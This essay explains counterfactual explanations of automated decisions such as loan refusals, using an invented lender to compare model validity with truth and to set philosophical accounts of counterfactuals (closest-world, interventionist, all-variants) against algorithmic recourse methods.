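# Counterfactual explanations of algorithmic decisions and when they are true

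## What a counterfactual explanation says and what it is for

A counterfactual explanation is a statement that a decision would have been different if certain inputs had taken other, specified values. For example, a bank whose software turns down a loan application might tell the applicant, "If your income had been £50,000, we would have offered you the loan." The "if" clause is the antecedent, and the "would have" clause is the consequent. The same form can explain a rejected job application or a hospital's estimate that a patient is at high risk of an illness.

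Counterfactual explanations attract interest because a modern machine-learning system can have millions of internal variables, and describing them does little to help a layperson. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*, proposed instead telling the person which facts about the case, had they been different, would have led to another result. Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han (2020), in *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems*, point to a precursor, 2014 work by David Martens and Provost on software that sorts documents into classes. It explained a classification with a set of words whose removal would have changed it. Huang and Grote (2026) write in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* that counterfactuals have since become the standard way for machine-learning researchers to help people understand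 decisions made about them.

### The 2017 definition

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell give counterfactual explanations this form: the system returned score *p* because the variables *V* had the values *v*₁, *v*₂ and so on; if *V* had instead had the values *v*₁′, *v*₂′ and so on, and every other variable had stayed the same, the system would have returned score *p*′. The values the system used are the factual input. The altered values, together with the unaltered rest, are the counterfactual input. In their example, a lender refuses an applicant with an income of £30,000 but would have accepted the same applicant at £45,000. They say an ideal explanation alters the values as little as possible. To look for one, they use an optimisation routine that weighs the change in score against a distance function, which measures how far the counterfactual input is from the factual one.

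The template describes only the system. Wachter and colleagues adapt it from the philosophy of knowledge, where a belief can depend on a fact in the sense that the person would not have held the belief had the fact been otherwise. Even a silly belief can depend on a fact in this way, and their example is someone who trusts a person for being a Capricorn. Similarly, a low income can explain a refusal even if income has no bearing on who repays. Fernández-Loría and colleagues make the same point from an engineering perspective. Anyone who can alter a computer system's inputs and watch its output can observe the counterfactual directly, which is rarely possible with natural phenomena. Such observations show what caused the system's decision, but they need not reveal anything about causes outside the computer.

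A statement in this template also gives the outcome at only a single point. In an interview published by the Oxford Internet Institute, Mittelstadt described an applicant whom a lender refuses at an income of £30,000 and would have accepted at £35,000. The applicant may conclude that any income above £35,000 would be accepted, but the lender's system might refuse an income above £40,000 because of a change in tax bracket. "If your income had been £35,000" does not mean "if your income had been £35,000 or more", though most people would probably hear it that way.

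Not everyone uses the 2017 wording. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) observes that no single definition exists and sets out axioms that a method for producing counterfactuals may or may not satisfy. One of them, "sceptical validity", requires that the explanation be certain to change the decision. Fernández-Loría and colleagues define an explanation as a set of inputs such that changing all of them to chosen alternative values changes the decision, but changing only some of them does not. The second condition excludes inputs that are not needed to change the decision. Their definition also differs from the 2017 template in that it concerns decisions rather than scores.

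### An invented loan

A small example makes the difference easy to see. The lender, the applicant and all the numbers in it are invented. The lender scores each application with the formula

Score = 0.04 × income − 0.05 × debt + 0.1 × years in current job − 0.8 × missed payments,

with income and debt in thousands of pounds. Approval needs a score of at least 0.8. After the scoring, a separate rule refuses anyone who has an income above £60,000 and has spent less than two years in the job (the lender, say, has had trouble with fabricated salaries).

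The applicant earns £30,000, owes £10,000, has been in the job for one year and has missed one payment. The score is 1.2 − 0.5 + 0.1 − 0.8 = 0.0, and the lender refuses. Each later row of the table changes only one of the four values.

| Input | Score | At least 0.8? | Lender's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual input | 0.0 | No | Refusal |
| Income of £50,000 | 0.8 | Yes | Approval |
| No missed payment | 0.8 | Yes | Approval |
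| Nine years in the job | 0.8 | Yes | Approval |
| No debt | 0.5 | No | Refusal |
| Income of £65,000 | 1.4 | Yes | Refusal |

Any one of three changes would have been enough to change the decision, so the lender could send any of three letters, and each would be correct. For the row without debt, the sentence "If you had had no debt, your score would have been 0.5" also fits the 2017 template exactly, since a different value would have produced a different score, but the decision would have been the same.

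### The model and the system around it

The formula is the lender's model, the function that turns input data into a score or class. (A real model would be trained on past loans.) The threshold of 0.8 turns the score into a provisional yes or no. The decision system includes the model, the threshold, the rule about high incomes in new jobs, the data feeds that supplied the four figures, and any staff member who can intervene before the letter goes out.

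Fernández-Loría and colleagues insist on distinguishing a model's prediction from the decision it informs. A credit model typically estimates how likely someone is to default, while the lender has to decide whether to grant credit. That decision may also depend on estimates of cost and profit, so a lender may accept a fairly risky borrower if the interest rate is high enough.

They use a toy calculation to show that the input contributing most to a score can have no effect on the decision. Three inputs, A₁, A₂ and A₃, all equal 1. The score is A₁ + A₂ + 10A₁A₃ + 10A₂A₃, which comes to 22, and the system acts when the score is at least 1. SHAP, a popular method that divides a score among the inputs that produced it, gives A₃ a weight of 10 and the other two a weight of 6 each, so A₃ looks like the main reason for the decision. But with A₃ set to zero the score is still 2, and the system acts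 as before. The decision changes only when A₁ and A₂ are both set to zero, whether A₃ is 0 or 1.

Querying the model cannot reveal how human judgement affects a decision. Huang and Grote assume full automation to simplify their analysis, but concede that this is unrealistic in many fields where formal rules require a person in the process. An official who makes the final decision may misuse a good prediction or compensate for a poor one.

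### Valid and true

A counterfactual input is a row of data. It is valid if the model returns the other output for that row, which a single query can settle. In the loan example, a valid input gets a score on the other side of the threshold. A counterfactual statement is a claim about what an institution would have done. It is true if the decision system would have decided as claimed, under a stated account of what makes counterfactuals true (philosophers have offered more than one).

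The last row of the table shows a counterfactual explanation that is valid but false. An income of £65,000 takes the score to 1.4, so the input is valid. But the sentence "If your income had been £65,000, we would have offered you the loan" is false, because the rule applied after scoring would have stopped the application. A program with access to only the formula and the threshold could produce that sentence for thousands of applicants and pass every test of validity. A statement may also be true even though the model's score for the counterfactual input falls short, if the lender's staff habitually approve near misses by hand.

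When an applicant reads "If your income had been £50,000, we would have offered you the loan", it is easy to run together three claims:

- Given an income of 50 and the other three values unchanged, the model would have returned 0.8.
- The lender would have approved the application.
- If the applicant now raises her income to £50,000 and applies again, she will get the loan.

The claim about the model is the easiest to establish. Establishing the claim about the lender requires knowing the whole process from data to letter, as it stood on the day of the decision. Because models change, Wachter and colleagues hold that the counterfactual has to be calculated using the model as it was when the decision was made, either by computing it immediately or by archiving a copy of the model. In the example, both claims are correct for an income of £50,000.

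The forecast, however, can be wrong. If the applicant finds a new employer who pays £50,000, her years in the job drop from one to zero, her score comes to 0.7, and the lender refuses her again. If she instead stays where she is for two more years and her pay rises to £45,000, she reaches 0.8 on less money than the letter mentioned. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, use the same two features, income and length of employment, to argue that a change in a feature is not an action. People change jobs or wait for a rise, and either action changes several features at once. Lenders also retrain their models as the economy and borrowers' behaviour shift, so the formula may be different by the time she reapplies.

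None of this makes the original letter false, because it described a version of her past application in which her income was higher and her time in the job was the same. Wachter and colleagues acknowledge this limit, noting that a rise in income may bring other changes with it when someone changes career. They suggest that a lender could freeze the model for a given person, or agree by contract to grant the loan if she meets the stated terms within a set period. Either arrangement would make the forecast more reliable by adding a commitment that the explanation does not contain.

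### Five uses

Wachter and colleagues propose that counterfactual explanations should help people understand why a system reached a decision, give them grounds to contest it, and show them what they could change to get the result they want under the current model. Each of these aims requires the explanation to be accurate in a different way.

Helping an applicant understand a decision is the least demanding purpose of a counterfactual explanation, because any true counterfactual shows her one factor the decision depended on. The explanation is still partial, since an applicant who hears only about her income never learns that a single missed payment counted against her as much as a £20,000 lower salary would have. Barocas and colleagues warn that counterfactuals may hide the factors that counted most heavily against people by steering them towards what they could most easily change.

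Someone can use a counterfactual explanation to contest a past decision. Huang and Grote discuss Kyle Behm, a job applicant with bipolar disorder whose rejections led to a discrimination lawsuit over the use of personality tests. His case depends on the counterfactual that he would have got an interview had he not scored badly on the test. If that is not true of the model, they argue, it is hard to see how he could build a case. If it is true, he still has to show that his illness lowered his score and that it had little or no bearing on the job. They ask only for enough evidence to trigger a review, which is less than he would need to overturn the decision, but a merely plausible counterfactual would not be enough even for a review.

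Recourse, meaning something a person can do to get a different decision in future, depends on the forecast. It also calls for different content than contesting a decision does. Someone alleging age discrimination may be able to rest their whole case on being told that a younger candidate would have got the interview, but this doesn't help someone plan next year's applications. Huang and Grote conclude that we shouldn't expect one counterfactual to serve both purposes.

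Two further uses depend more on the exact wording and the exact number. One is the data check, in which a person uses an explanation to find errors in what the system held about her. Wachter and colleagues call this a "guided audit", because a person with thousands of records on file cannot vet them all, and the counterfactual picks out a few that mattered. If the missed payment in the loan example is a clerical mistake, the letter that mentions it exposes the mistake, and the letter about income does not. The number matters too. Huang and Grote imagine a mortgage applicant, Aisha, who learns that the bank would have approved her if her debt-to-income ratio had been below a certain figure. She works out that hers already is, and infers that the bank's record must be wrong. Her inference depends on the figure being right. If the letter gives 40% when the real limit is 36%, and her ratio is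 38%, she will report an error that does not exist. The same mistake would do much less harm to someone who only wanted a target to save towards.

Developers also use counterfactuals to find faults in a system. Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict the first-year grades of law students from their earlier grades, entrance-exam scores and race. They then asked, for five students, what would have had to be different for the network to predict an average grade. When they restricted the race variable to its two recorded values, the counterfactuals for both black students included a change of race to white, while those for the three white students left race unchanged. The network's predictions for the two black students therefore depended on race. Wachter and colleagues caution that a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged is not evidence that race was irrelevant.

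A developer also has to know which part of the system a counterfactual describes. Suppose a second applicant to the invented lender earns £65,000, is otherwise identical to the first, and complains about being refused. An engineer who queries only the model will find a score of 1.4 and nothing to fix. If the engineer tests the whole system instead, they will find that the applicant would have been approved with an income of £60,000 or with two years in the job, and will check the rule.

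## When the statement is true

In the invented example, the applicant earned £30,000, so the lender never handled an application from her with an income of £50,000. Judging any claim about what the lender would have done with such an application requires a rule for choosing which imagined situations matter. Philosophers and computer scientists have proposed several rules, three of which bear on algorithmic decisions. The lender's letter is true under all three as it stands, but they give different results if "at least" is added: "If your income had been at least £50,000, we would have offered you the loan."

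Below, A stands for the antecedent, C for the consequent, and A > C for the counterfactual "if A had been the case, C would have been the case".

### Why ordinary logic is not enough

In textbook logic, "if A, then C" is a material conditional, which is false only when A is true and C is false. The applicant did not earn £50,000, so A is false and every material conditional that starts from it is true, including the one that ends in a refusal. On this reading, a lender could say anything about the applicant at £50,000 without being wrong. Some philosophers defend the material conditional as the meaning of plain sentences such as "If she catches the train, she will be here by five", but Dorothy Edgington points out that even they have to treat "If she had caught the train" as the start of a logically stronger claim.

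The strict conditional is stronger because it is true only if C holds in every possible situation in which A holds. This requirement is too strong. If the applicant had an income of £50,000 but two missed payments instead of one, she would score 0.0 and the lender would refuse her. That situation is possible, so the letter is false on the strict reading, even though it was not about a second missed payment.

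Asher, Paul and Russell (2020), in *Fair and Adequate Explanations*, give a sequence of the same kind. A bank tells a woman who earns €50,000 that she would have got a loan if she had earned €100,000. She would not have got it if she had earned €100,000 or more but had been convicted of serious financial fraud. She would have got it if, in addition, a court had then overturned the conviction and she had received a medal. All three statements can be true together, whereas a true strict conditional stays true whatever is added to its antecedent.

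Counterfactuals also differ from strict conditionals in that they often can't be chained. Suppose the applicant would have earned £50,000 if she had moved to a rival firm, and the lender would have approved her if she had earned £50,000. It doesn't follow that the lender would have approved her if she had moved, because the move would also have reset her time in the job. For similar reasons, *Explainability Requirements as Hyperproperties* (2025), which gives counterfactuals a formal meaning for systems of several agents, does not define a counterfactual as "the agent knows that if A then C". Knowledge in this sense covers every situation the agent cannot rule out, however remote.

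The strict conditional still has defenders. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019), Kai von Fintel and Anthony Gillies led a revival that explains the apparent failures by a change of context. Mentioning a second missed payment adds possibilities that nobody was considering before. Their evidence is that the order of the sentences matters. After "If your income had been £50,000 and you had missed two payments, we would have refused you", the claim that £50,000 would have been enough sounds wrong. But the defenders then have to say which possibilities a mention adds, and some of them answer "the most similar ones". Chance is another difficulty for them. "If this fair coin had been flipped, it would have landed heads" seems to have a probability of one half, but as a strict conditional it would have a probability of zero, because flipping a fair coin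 certainly doesn't guarantee heads.

In 1947, Nelson Goodman described the problem of deciding which facts to hold fixed when judging a counterfactual. "If I had struck this match, it would have lit" relies on many other facts, including that the room contained oxygen and that the match was dry. It cannot rely on every actual fact, because one of them is that the match did not light. Goodman saw that keeping only the facts that would still have held if the match had been struck would not solve the problem, because it explains one counterfactual by means of others.

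*The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) describes a procedure shared by similarity and causal accounts: decide which facts stay fixed, vary the antecedent, and work out the effect on the consequent. For the lender, the fixed facts include the applicant's debt, her time in the job, her missed payment, the formula, the threshold and the rule about high incomes, but they cannot include the refusal. Much of the disagreement that follows is about whether to vary the antecedent as little as possible, set it to one stated value, or vary it in every way its wording allows.

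### The closest case

Robert Stalnaker in 1968 and David Lewis in 1973 replaced "every possible situation" with "the closest ones". Both start from possible worlds, which are complete ways things might have gone, and order them by how closely they resemble the actual world. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives Lewis's version as follows:

A > C is true at a world *w* if and only if

- no world accessible from *w* makes A true, or
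- some accessible world where A and C both hold is closer to *w* than any accessible world where A holds and C does not.

An accessible world is one that counts as possible from the standpoint of *w*. Where there are always closest worlds to be found, the condition reduces to something simpler: C holds in all the closest worlds where A holds. (Stalnaker's version selects a single closest world.)

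The letter about £50,000 now counts as true. A world where the applicant earned more and also missed a second payment is further from the actual world than one where she only earned more, so it doesn't affect whether the letter is true. It matters only when the antecedent mentions a second missed payment.

Whether the statement is true then depends on what makes one world closer than another. Lewis first relied on our everyday sense of overall resemblance, and Kit Fine showed in 1975 why that fails. In his example, Nixon has a button that would launch nuclear missiles but never presses it. The sentence "If Nixon had pressed the button, there would have been a nuclear war" seems true, but overall resemblance makes it false, because a world where he presses the button and a short circuit prevents the launch resembles ours far more than a world after a nuclear war does. The same problem arises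 for the lender's letter. A world where the applicant earned £50,000 but was still refused because of a software fault matches the actual outcome better than a world where she got the loan.

In 1979 Lewis replaced overall resemblance with a ranked list of criteria. The first is to avoid large violations of the laws of nature, the second is to keep as much of history as possible exactly the same, and the third is to avoid small violations. Approximate similarity in particular facts counts for little or nothing. The convenient short circuit needs an extra violation and gains only approximate similarity, so it no longer makes a world count as closer.

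This ranking also has counterexamples. Suppose someone declines to bet on heads, and the coin lands heads. "If you had bet heads, you would have won" seems true, but only if we hold fixed the particular fact that the coin landed heads. Lewis admitted that he did not know what to make of such cases. The same question would arise if a lender sent some applications to a manual check at random, since the letter's truth could depend on whether the result of the draw is held fixed.

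*The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* counts the vagueness of similarity as a serious defect, because irrelevant worlds can determine whether an ordinary counterfactual is true. Lewis thought his theory should be vague, since counterfactuals themselves are vague. He may be right about English, but the vagueness is awkward for a lender that has to decide whether a letter is accurate enough to send.

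### Closeness as distance between inputs

For software, choosing a distance function removes much of the vagueness. Asher and colleagues treat each possible input to a classifier as a world. The distance function determines which inputs are closer to the factual one, and "the system makes prediction π" is true at an input exactly when the classifier returns π for it. Fine's objection does not apply here, because closeness depends only on the inputs, and the same classifier operates in every world, so no world contains a short circuit.

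Asher and colleagues prove that, with a suitable distance function, "if A, the system would have predicted π" is true at the factual input exactly when some minimal change to the features makes A true and produces π. Engineers already have fast methods for finding small changes that flip a classifier's output, usually to attack the classifier or make it harder to fool. The proof means that the same methods can produce true counterfactuals. The simplest distance function Asher and colleagues use adds up the changes to each feature. They concede that this function assumes the features are independent of one another and include every causally relevant factor, and that both assumptions are false of typical learning systems.

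Liu and Lorini (2021), in *A Unified Logical Framework for Explanations in Classifier Systems*, build a logic for classifiers whose input features are all yes-or-no. They measure how similar two inputs are by counting the features that have the same value in both. In their example, Alice applies for a loan. She is employed, is not male, and rents an apartment in the city centre. The classifier accepts applicants who are employed and are either male or own property, so it rejects her. The closest input in which Alice owns property differs from her actual one only in that feature, and the classifier accepts it. "If Alice had owned property, she would have got the loan" is therefore true, and so is "If Alice had been male, she would have got the loan".

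Their language also contains an operator for "other things being equal". For any set *X* of features, the formula [*X*]φ is true at an input if φ is true at every input that agrees with it on all the features in *X*. This definition does not use closeness.

Neither framework specifies which function to use as the classifier. A lender has to use the whole decision system as that function to check whether a letter is true, and not merely whether its counterfactual input is valid.

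### Setting a variable

The computer scientists Judea Pearl and Joseph Halpern evaluate counterfactuals with a system of equations. Pearl calls the approach "structural", in honour of the structural equation models that econometricians developed in the 1940s and 1950s. A structural model has variables whose values come from outside the model, variables whose values the model determines, and a function for each of the latter that computes its value from the others. In these terms the lender's decision system has four equations:

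- Score = the lender's formula applied to income, debt, years in the job and missed payments
- Pass = yes if the score is at least 0.8, otherwise no
- Block = yes if income is above 60 and years is below 2, otherwise no
- Approve = yes if pass is yes and block is no, otherwise no

The counterfactual A > C is true if C holds after an intervention that makes A true. Intervening on a variable means removing the equation that normally determines it, setting it to the value given in A, and recomputing everything that depends on it. Setting income to 50 gives a score of 0.8, a pass and no block, so the lender approves. Setting it to 65 gives a score of 1.4 and a pass, but also a block, so the lender refuses.

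Removing the equation makes a difference when the antecedent concerns something that the system computes. One example is "If your score had been 1.4, we would have offered you the loan". An intervention overwrites the score and leaves the applicant's income at £30,000, so the rule does not block her and the statement is true. Someone might instead ask how her score could have come to be 1.4, and suppose that she earned £65,000. On that reading the rule blocks her and the statement is false. Philosophers use the term "backtracking" for this reasoning from the antecedent back to what would have led to it. A letter that mentions a score encourages backtracking, because people cannot change a score directly.

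When an antecedent gives an input one definite value, closeness and intervention usually give the same result. The input that differs from the applicant's only in having an income of £50,000 is both the closest one with that income and the result of setting income to that value. Liu and Lorini observe that a classifier is a very simple causal system, with inputs, an output and nothing in between, so many of the usual disputes about causation do not arise. David Galles and Pearl linked closeness and intervention more generally by defining one world as closer than another if fewer local interventions are needed to reach it, as Aguilera-Ventura, Liu and colleagues (2025) recount in *A Non-Interventionist Approach to Causal Reasoning based on Lewisian Counterfactuals*.

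An intervention is a step in a calculation, and someone has to say which real-world actions it stands for. Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald (2025) illustrate the problem with a dialogue in *What is causal about causal models and representations?* Sofia is sure that one measured quantity, A, causes another, B, and predicts that setting B to 5 will not change A. Omar does something that makes B equal to 5, but A changes too. Sofia replies that he must have intervened on A as well, so he has not carried out her intervention. If she can always say this, no experiment can prove her wrong. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that any way of matching actions to interventions that meets a certain set of desirable requirements is circular in this way.

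The problem mostly doesn't arise when a letter explains a past decision, because the intervention can be to overwrite the income field in the stored application and run the system again with every other field unchanged. When the same sentence is used as advice, it doesn't specify an intervention, because it doesn't say how the applicant is to reach £50,000.

### Every variant

Hudetz and Crawford (2022), in *Variation semantics*, argue that neither similarity nor intervention is adequate for judging explanations of algorithmic decisions, because both class too many counterfactuals as true. They propose a different condition:

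The counterfactual A > C is true at a possibility ω if and only if C is true at every variant of ω at which A is true, other things being equal.

"Other things" need not mean all other things, because the applicant's score has to change when her income rises, and other features may also depend on income. But the condition does not rank variants by closeness, so a variant in which income is £65,000 counts as much as one in which it is £50,000.

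This condition differs from the strict conditional because it is restricted to variants. The case that made the strict reading too demanding, an income of £50,000 with a second missed payment, is not a variant for the original letter if missed payments are held fixed. A longer letter whose antecedent includes a second missed payment cannot hold that fact fixed, so its variants are different. The original letter can therefore be true while the longer one is false, without any appeal to distance.

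### An income of at least £50,000

If the applicant's debt, her year in the job and her missed payment stay the same, every income from £50,000 to £60,000 leads to approval, with scores from 0.8 to 1.2. Every income above £60,000 leads to refusal because the separate rule applies.

"If your income had been at least £50,000, we would have offered you the loan" is true on the similarity account if closeness means distance in pounds. The closest income that satisfies the antecedent is £50,000, and the lender would approve the applicant at that income. An income of £65,000 is further from the facts, so it doesn't affect whether the statement is true. The statement is false on the all-variants test, because £65,000 also satisfies the antecedent and the lender would refuse the applicant at that income.

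The standard interventionist account assigns no truth value to a counterfactual about an income of "at least 50", because an intervention sets the income variable to a single number. Pearl acknowledges in *Physical and Metaphysical Counterfactuals* that the structural account excludes antecedents such as "had *X* been *x*₁ or *x*₂", whereas the closest-world account gives every counterfactual a truth value. A range is a long list of alternatives joined by "or", so the structural account excludes it too.

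The table applies each account to the sentence "If your income had been …, we would have offered you the loan".

| Income named in the letter | Closest case, in pounds | Intervention | All variants |
|---|---|---|---|
| £50,000 | True | True | True |
| £65,000 | False | False | False |
| At least £50,000 | True | No verdict | False |
| Between £50,000 and £60,000 | True | No verdict | True |

The lender example also shows how easily a counterfactual can be true when closeness is measured in pounds. One such counterfactual is "If your income had been more than £45,000, we would have refused you". Incomes just above £45,000 score just over 0.6, so the lender refuses. If income can take any value, no income above £45,000 is the closest one, which is why Lewis needs his longer condition. That condition holds here because £45,001 leads to refusal and is closer to the facts than any income that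 leads to approval. The lender could therefore truthfully write to the same applicant that an income of more than £45,000 would have meant a refusal and that an income of at least £50,000 would have meant a loan. An applicant who received both letters would reasonably conclude that one of them was a mistake. Both statements fail the all-variants test.

The disagreement also appears inside Liu and Lorini's logic. The applicant's income can be replaced with two yes-or-no features, "at least £50,000" and "above £60,000", neither of which she has. The closest input with "at least £50,000" changes only that feature, and the decision system approves, so their counterfactual is true. But if the set *X* contains debt, years and missed payments, [*X*](at least £50,000 → approved) does not hold, because the operator also covers the input with both income features, where the rule prevents approval.

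### Replies on behalf of similarity

A defender of the similarity account can answer that closeness need not be measured in pounds. Counterfactuals depend on context. In an example of Quine's, someone discussing Caesar's brutality might say that if Caesar had been in charge in the Korean War, he would have used the atom bomb, while someone discussing his choice of weapons might say that he would have used catapults. In the same way, a letter that names a range may set a context in which every income in the range counts as equally close. Then £65,000 is one of the closest incomes, and the statement is false on the similarity account.

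An ordinary distance function has this effect. Suppose closeness means the number of features that change, as it does for Liu and Lorini, but income is a single feature with many values. Applications at £50,000 and £65,000 both differ from the applicant's in exactly one feature, so they tie and the range statement is false. Splitting income into two yes-or-no features broke the tie and made the statement true, so whether it is true can depend on how a programmer chose to store income.

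I think this reply succeeds against the charge that similarity must class too many counterfactuals as true, but it has a price.

The reply shows that the similarity account need not count too many counterfactuals as true, but also that calling one "true on the similarity account" means little unless we specify the distance function.

Aguilera-Ventura and colleagues give an even stricter similarity account, which classes fewer counterfactuals as true than most people would. In their semantics, a state consists of facts and causal rules. One state is at least as close as another if it keeps every rule the other keeps and changes no fact that the other doesn't. In their example, pressing key 3 in a video game makes a character jump, and nobody is pressing anything at the moment. Compare two states in which the gamer presses key 3. The one that keeps the rule must also change whether the character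 jumps, and the one that drops the rule need not. Neither is closer, so on their account it is true only that the character *might* jump if the gamer pressed key 3. "If the gamer pressed key 3, the character would jump" becomes true once the antecedent adds that the rule stays the same.

Defenders of similarity can also object that an all-variants test counts too few statements as true. Suppose that Spain, neutral in the Second World War, preferred the Axis to the Allies and would never have joined both. It then seems true that if Spain had joined either side, it would have joined the Axis, but the test counts this as false because Spain joins the Allies in one variant. Thomas McKay and Peter van Inwagen used this example in 1977 against the principle that "if A or B, then C" entails both "if A, then C" and "if B, then C". Philosophers still dispute the principle. Cases like the letter about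 £50,000 support it, since most readers would take "at least £50,000" to cover £65,000.

A supporter of the all-variants test can answer that Spain's preferences are held fixed, so there is no variant in which Spain joins the Allies. But the lender can also hold facts fixed. If pay in the applicant's occupation stops at £55,000 and the lender holds that fixed, no variant includes an income of £65,000, and the range letter is true. So although the test doesn't need a distance function, someone still has to decide which facts to hold fixed.

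Alan Hájek argues that most ordinary counterfactuals are false. For example, physics leaves a minute chance that all the air in an office will end up outside it, so he concludes that "If I were in my office, I would breathe normally" is false. A lender's software is also subject to unlikely accidents, such as a power cut during scoring. Unless the facts held fixed rule these out, the all-variants test makes every letter false.

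### Replies on behalf of intervention

The basic interventionist account gives no verdict on the range letter, so it is not too generous in this example. There is even some reason to withhold a verdict. Mario Günther reports in *Disjunctive Antecedents for Causal Models* that Halpern and Pearl considered allowing causes of the form "A or B" but decided against it because they thought no such causes remain once all the relevant facts are known. One can argue similarly that if the applicant had earned at least £50,000, she would have earned some particular amount, and the lender should say which. The 2017 template already requires this, because it lists definite values.

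Others try to fill this gap by extending causal models. Vandenburgh, in *Causal Models and the Logic of Counterfactuals*, objects that existing models cover only a limited subset of counterfactuals, and extends them to more complex antecedents and to backtracking. Günther accepts Carolina Sartorio's argument that disjunctive causes exist, and adds disjunctive antecedents to Halpern and Pearl's semantics. Pearl extends the structural account with "imaging", a procedure that shifts probability from some possible worlds to others.

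Rosella and Sprenger (2023), in *Causal Modeling Semantics for Counterfactuals with Disjunctive Antecedents*, assign such a counterfactual a probability, which is a weighted average of the consequent's probability in each altered model that makes the antecedent true. Suppose "at least £50,000" covered just five equally weighted incomes: £50,000, £55,000, £60,000, £65,000 and £70,000. The lender approves three of the five, so the statement gets a probability of 0.6. That would at least warn the applicant that some incomes in the range would be refused. But a longer list or different weights would change the number, and the lender would have to justify both the list and the weights.

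### Relying on the verdict

If the range letter is true because it holds in the closest case, the applicant can draw a conclusion only about her own application with an income of £50,000. That is enough to show her that income mattered, and it may be enough to contest the decision if her complaint concerns that same income. She can't conclude anything about an income of £65,000. Suppose she treats the letter as a target, and six months later her employer raises her pay to £65,000. The lender refuses her again because she has still spent less than two years in the job, even though the letter was true on this account.

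If the letter is false by the all-variants test, at least one income in the range would have led to a refusal. Income may still have mattered, and £50,000 may still have been enough. An applicant who learned only that the letter was false might give up on a loan that an extra £20,000 a year would have secured. The lender would do better to correct the range to "between £50,000 and £60,000, with everything else in your application unchanged", although trying a few incomes is not enough to prove that every income in a range would be approved. An engineer can find the rule responsible by running the system at £65,000, the case that makes the letter false.

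When the interventionist account doesn't determine whether the statement is true, the lender has not yet specified which application to run. The lender can fix this by specifying £50,000, but that gives the applicant less information.

The difference matters most when someone uses the letter to check her data. Suppose the applicant really earned £65,000 and the lender had recorded £30,000 by mistake. She reads that an income of at least £50,000 would have got her the loan, and concludes that she was refused because of the mistake. But the lender would have refused her at £65,000 too. Her conclusion follows only if the statement is true for every income of at least £50,000. Choosing the approved income closest to the recorded £30,000 guarantees that it is true only for £50,000 itself.

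## Deciding what changes and what stays fixed

The letter about an income of £50,000 was true on all three accounts of truth because each calculation kept the applicant's time in her job at one year, an assumption the letter does not mention. Suppose her employer pays nobody in her post more than £35,000. She would have needed a different employer to have an income of £50,000, and her time in the job would have depended on when she moved. If she had moved the week before applying, she would have scored 0.7, the same as if she moved now and reapplied, and the lender would have refused her. If she had taken the better-paid job a year earlier instead of her current one, she would have scored 0.8 and got the loan.

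So the sentence about the applicant has no settled truth value until someone states which facts to hold fixed. Holding every other field in the application fixed gives one truth value, and holding her employer's pay scale and her career up to last week fixed gives the opposite one.

Von Kügelgen, Mohamed and Beckers write in *Backtracking Counterfactuals* (2023) that people working on counterfactuals have conventionally treated an altered circumstance as a "small miracle". The applicant's income becomes £50,000 with no explanation of how. Backtracking would explain the change, for example by a new employer, and keep the causal laws intact. An ordinary reader could reasonably read the letter either way.

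### Two policies

One policy is to change the named input and keep every other input at its recorded value. This answers what the model would output for the altered row, or what the whole decision system would output if the lender runs all of it. The other policy also changes the features that causally depend on the named one, so it answers what the person's application would have contained had that feature been different, and what the lender would have done with it.

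*A Survey of Algorithmic Recourse* (Karimi, Barthe and colleagues, 2022) separates two questions a loan applicant might ask. The first is what profile would have led to receiving the loan, and the second is what actions would have led the applicant to develop that profile. Answering the first requires knowing only how the model's output depends on its inputs. Answering the second also requires knowing how the inputs causally affect one another. Finding actions that would work also gives the profile they would produce, but finding a profile does not show which actions lead to it.

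As a partial remedy, Wachter and colleagues suggest calculating a change in income together with a change of career, so that the counterfactual describes a realistic possible world. Their template allows this because an antecedent can name several variables. The applicant would be told, "If your income had been £50,000 and you had just started a new job, we would still have refused you", which is true. But somebody must first know that the two changes go together.

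Neither policy is correct for every purpose. If a clerk typed the wrong income, correcting it doesn't change the other fields, so it is right to hold them constant. But if income changes because someone takes a new job, other fields change too, and holding them constant would be wrong.

### Recourse by intervention

*Algorithmic Recourse* (Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera, 2020) works out the second policy for people who want to change a decision. In its example, an applicant has a salary of $75,000 and savings of $25,000. The lender approves anyone whose salary plus five times their savings is at least $225,000, and her total is $200,000. She would need a salary of $100,000 if her savings stayed the same, or savings of $30,000 if her salary did.

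Now suppose that people in her position save 30% of their salary:

Savings = 0.3 × salary + U

Here U stands for everything else that affects savings. This equation and the lender's formula make up a small structural model, and Pearl's three-step procedure gives the effect of a rise in salary:

1. Abduction: work out U from the facts. It is 25,000 − 0.3 × 75,000 = 2,500.
2. Action: set salary to a new value, say $85,000.
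3. Prediction: recompute everything that depends on salary, keeping U the same. Savings become 25,500 + 2,500 = 28,000, and the lender's total becomes 85,000 + 5 × 28,000 = 225,000.

A salary of $85,000 is therefore enough, because the rise also increases her savings. (The extra $3,000 would presumably take her a year to put aside.)

Karimi and his co-authors then look for the action that takes the least effort instead of the nearest counterfactual input. They measure effort by how far the person moves each feature she acts on, as a share of that feature's range. On this measure, reaching the nearest counterfactual input, with $5,000 more in savings, takes about twice as much effort as the $10,000 rise.

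They also tried the method on a German credit dataset. For a 32-year-old man who wanted to borrow $1,938 over 24 months, the nearest counterfactual was the same man six years older. The intervention requiring the least effort was to wait one year and ask for $800 less, which also shortened the repayment period to 22 months. Across 50 people whom the model had classed as risky, actions based directly on counterfactual inputs required on average 39% more effort than the easiest interventions when the model was a logistic regression, and 65% more when it was a decision tree. These reductions in effort are real only if the causal equations are right, and the researchers had estimated those equations by linear regression.

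Dependence among features can also make a change less effective than it looks. Plečko, Wang and Bareinboim (2026), in *Causal Algorithmic Recourse*, describe a lender that requires income to exceed expenditure by at least 1 unit. An applicant has an income of 1 and spends 0.5. If her spending stays the same, 0.5 more income is enough. If each extra unit of income raises her spending by α, she needs 0.5/(1 − α) more, which is 1 unit when α is 0.5. When α is 1 or more, no increase in income will get her the loan. Ignoring dependence makes the target too low here, whereas it made the target too high in the savings example, so a lender cannot fix the problem by adding a safety margin to every letter.

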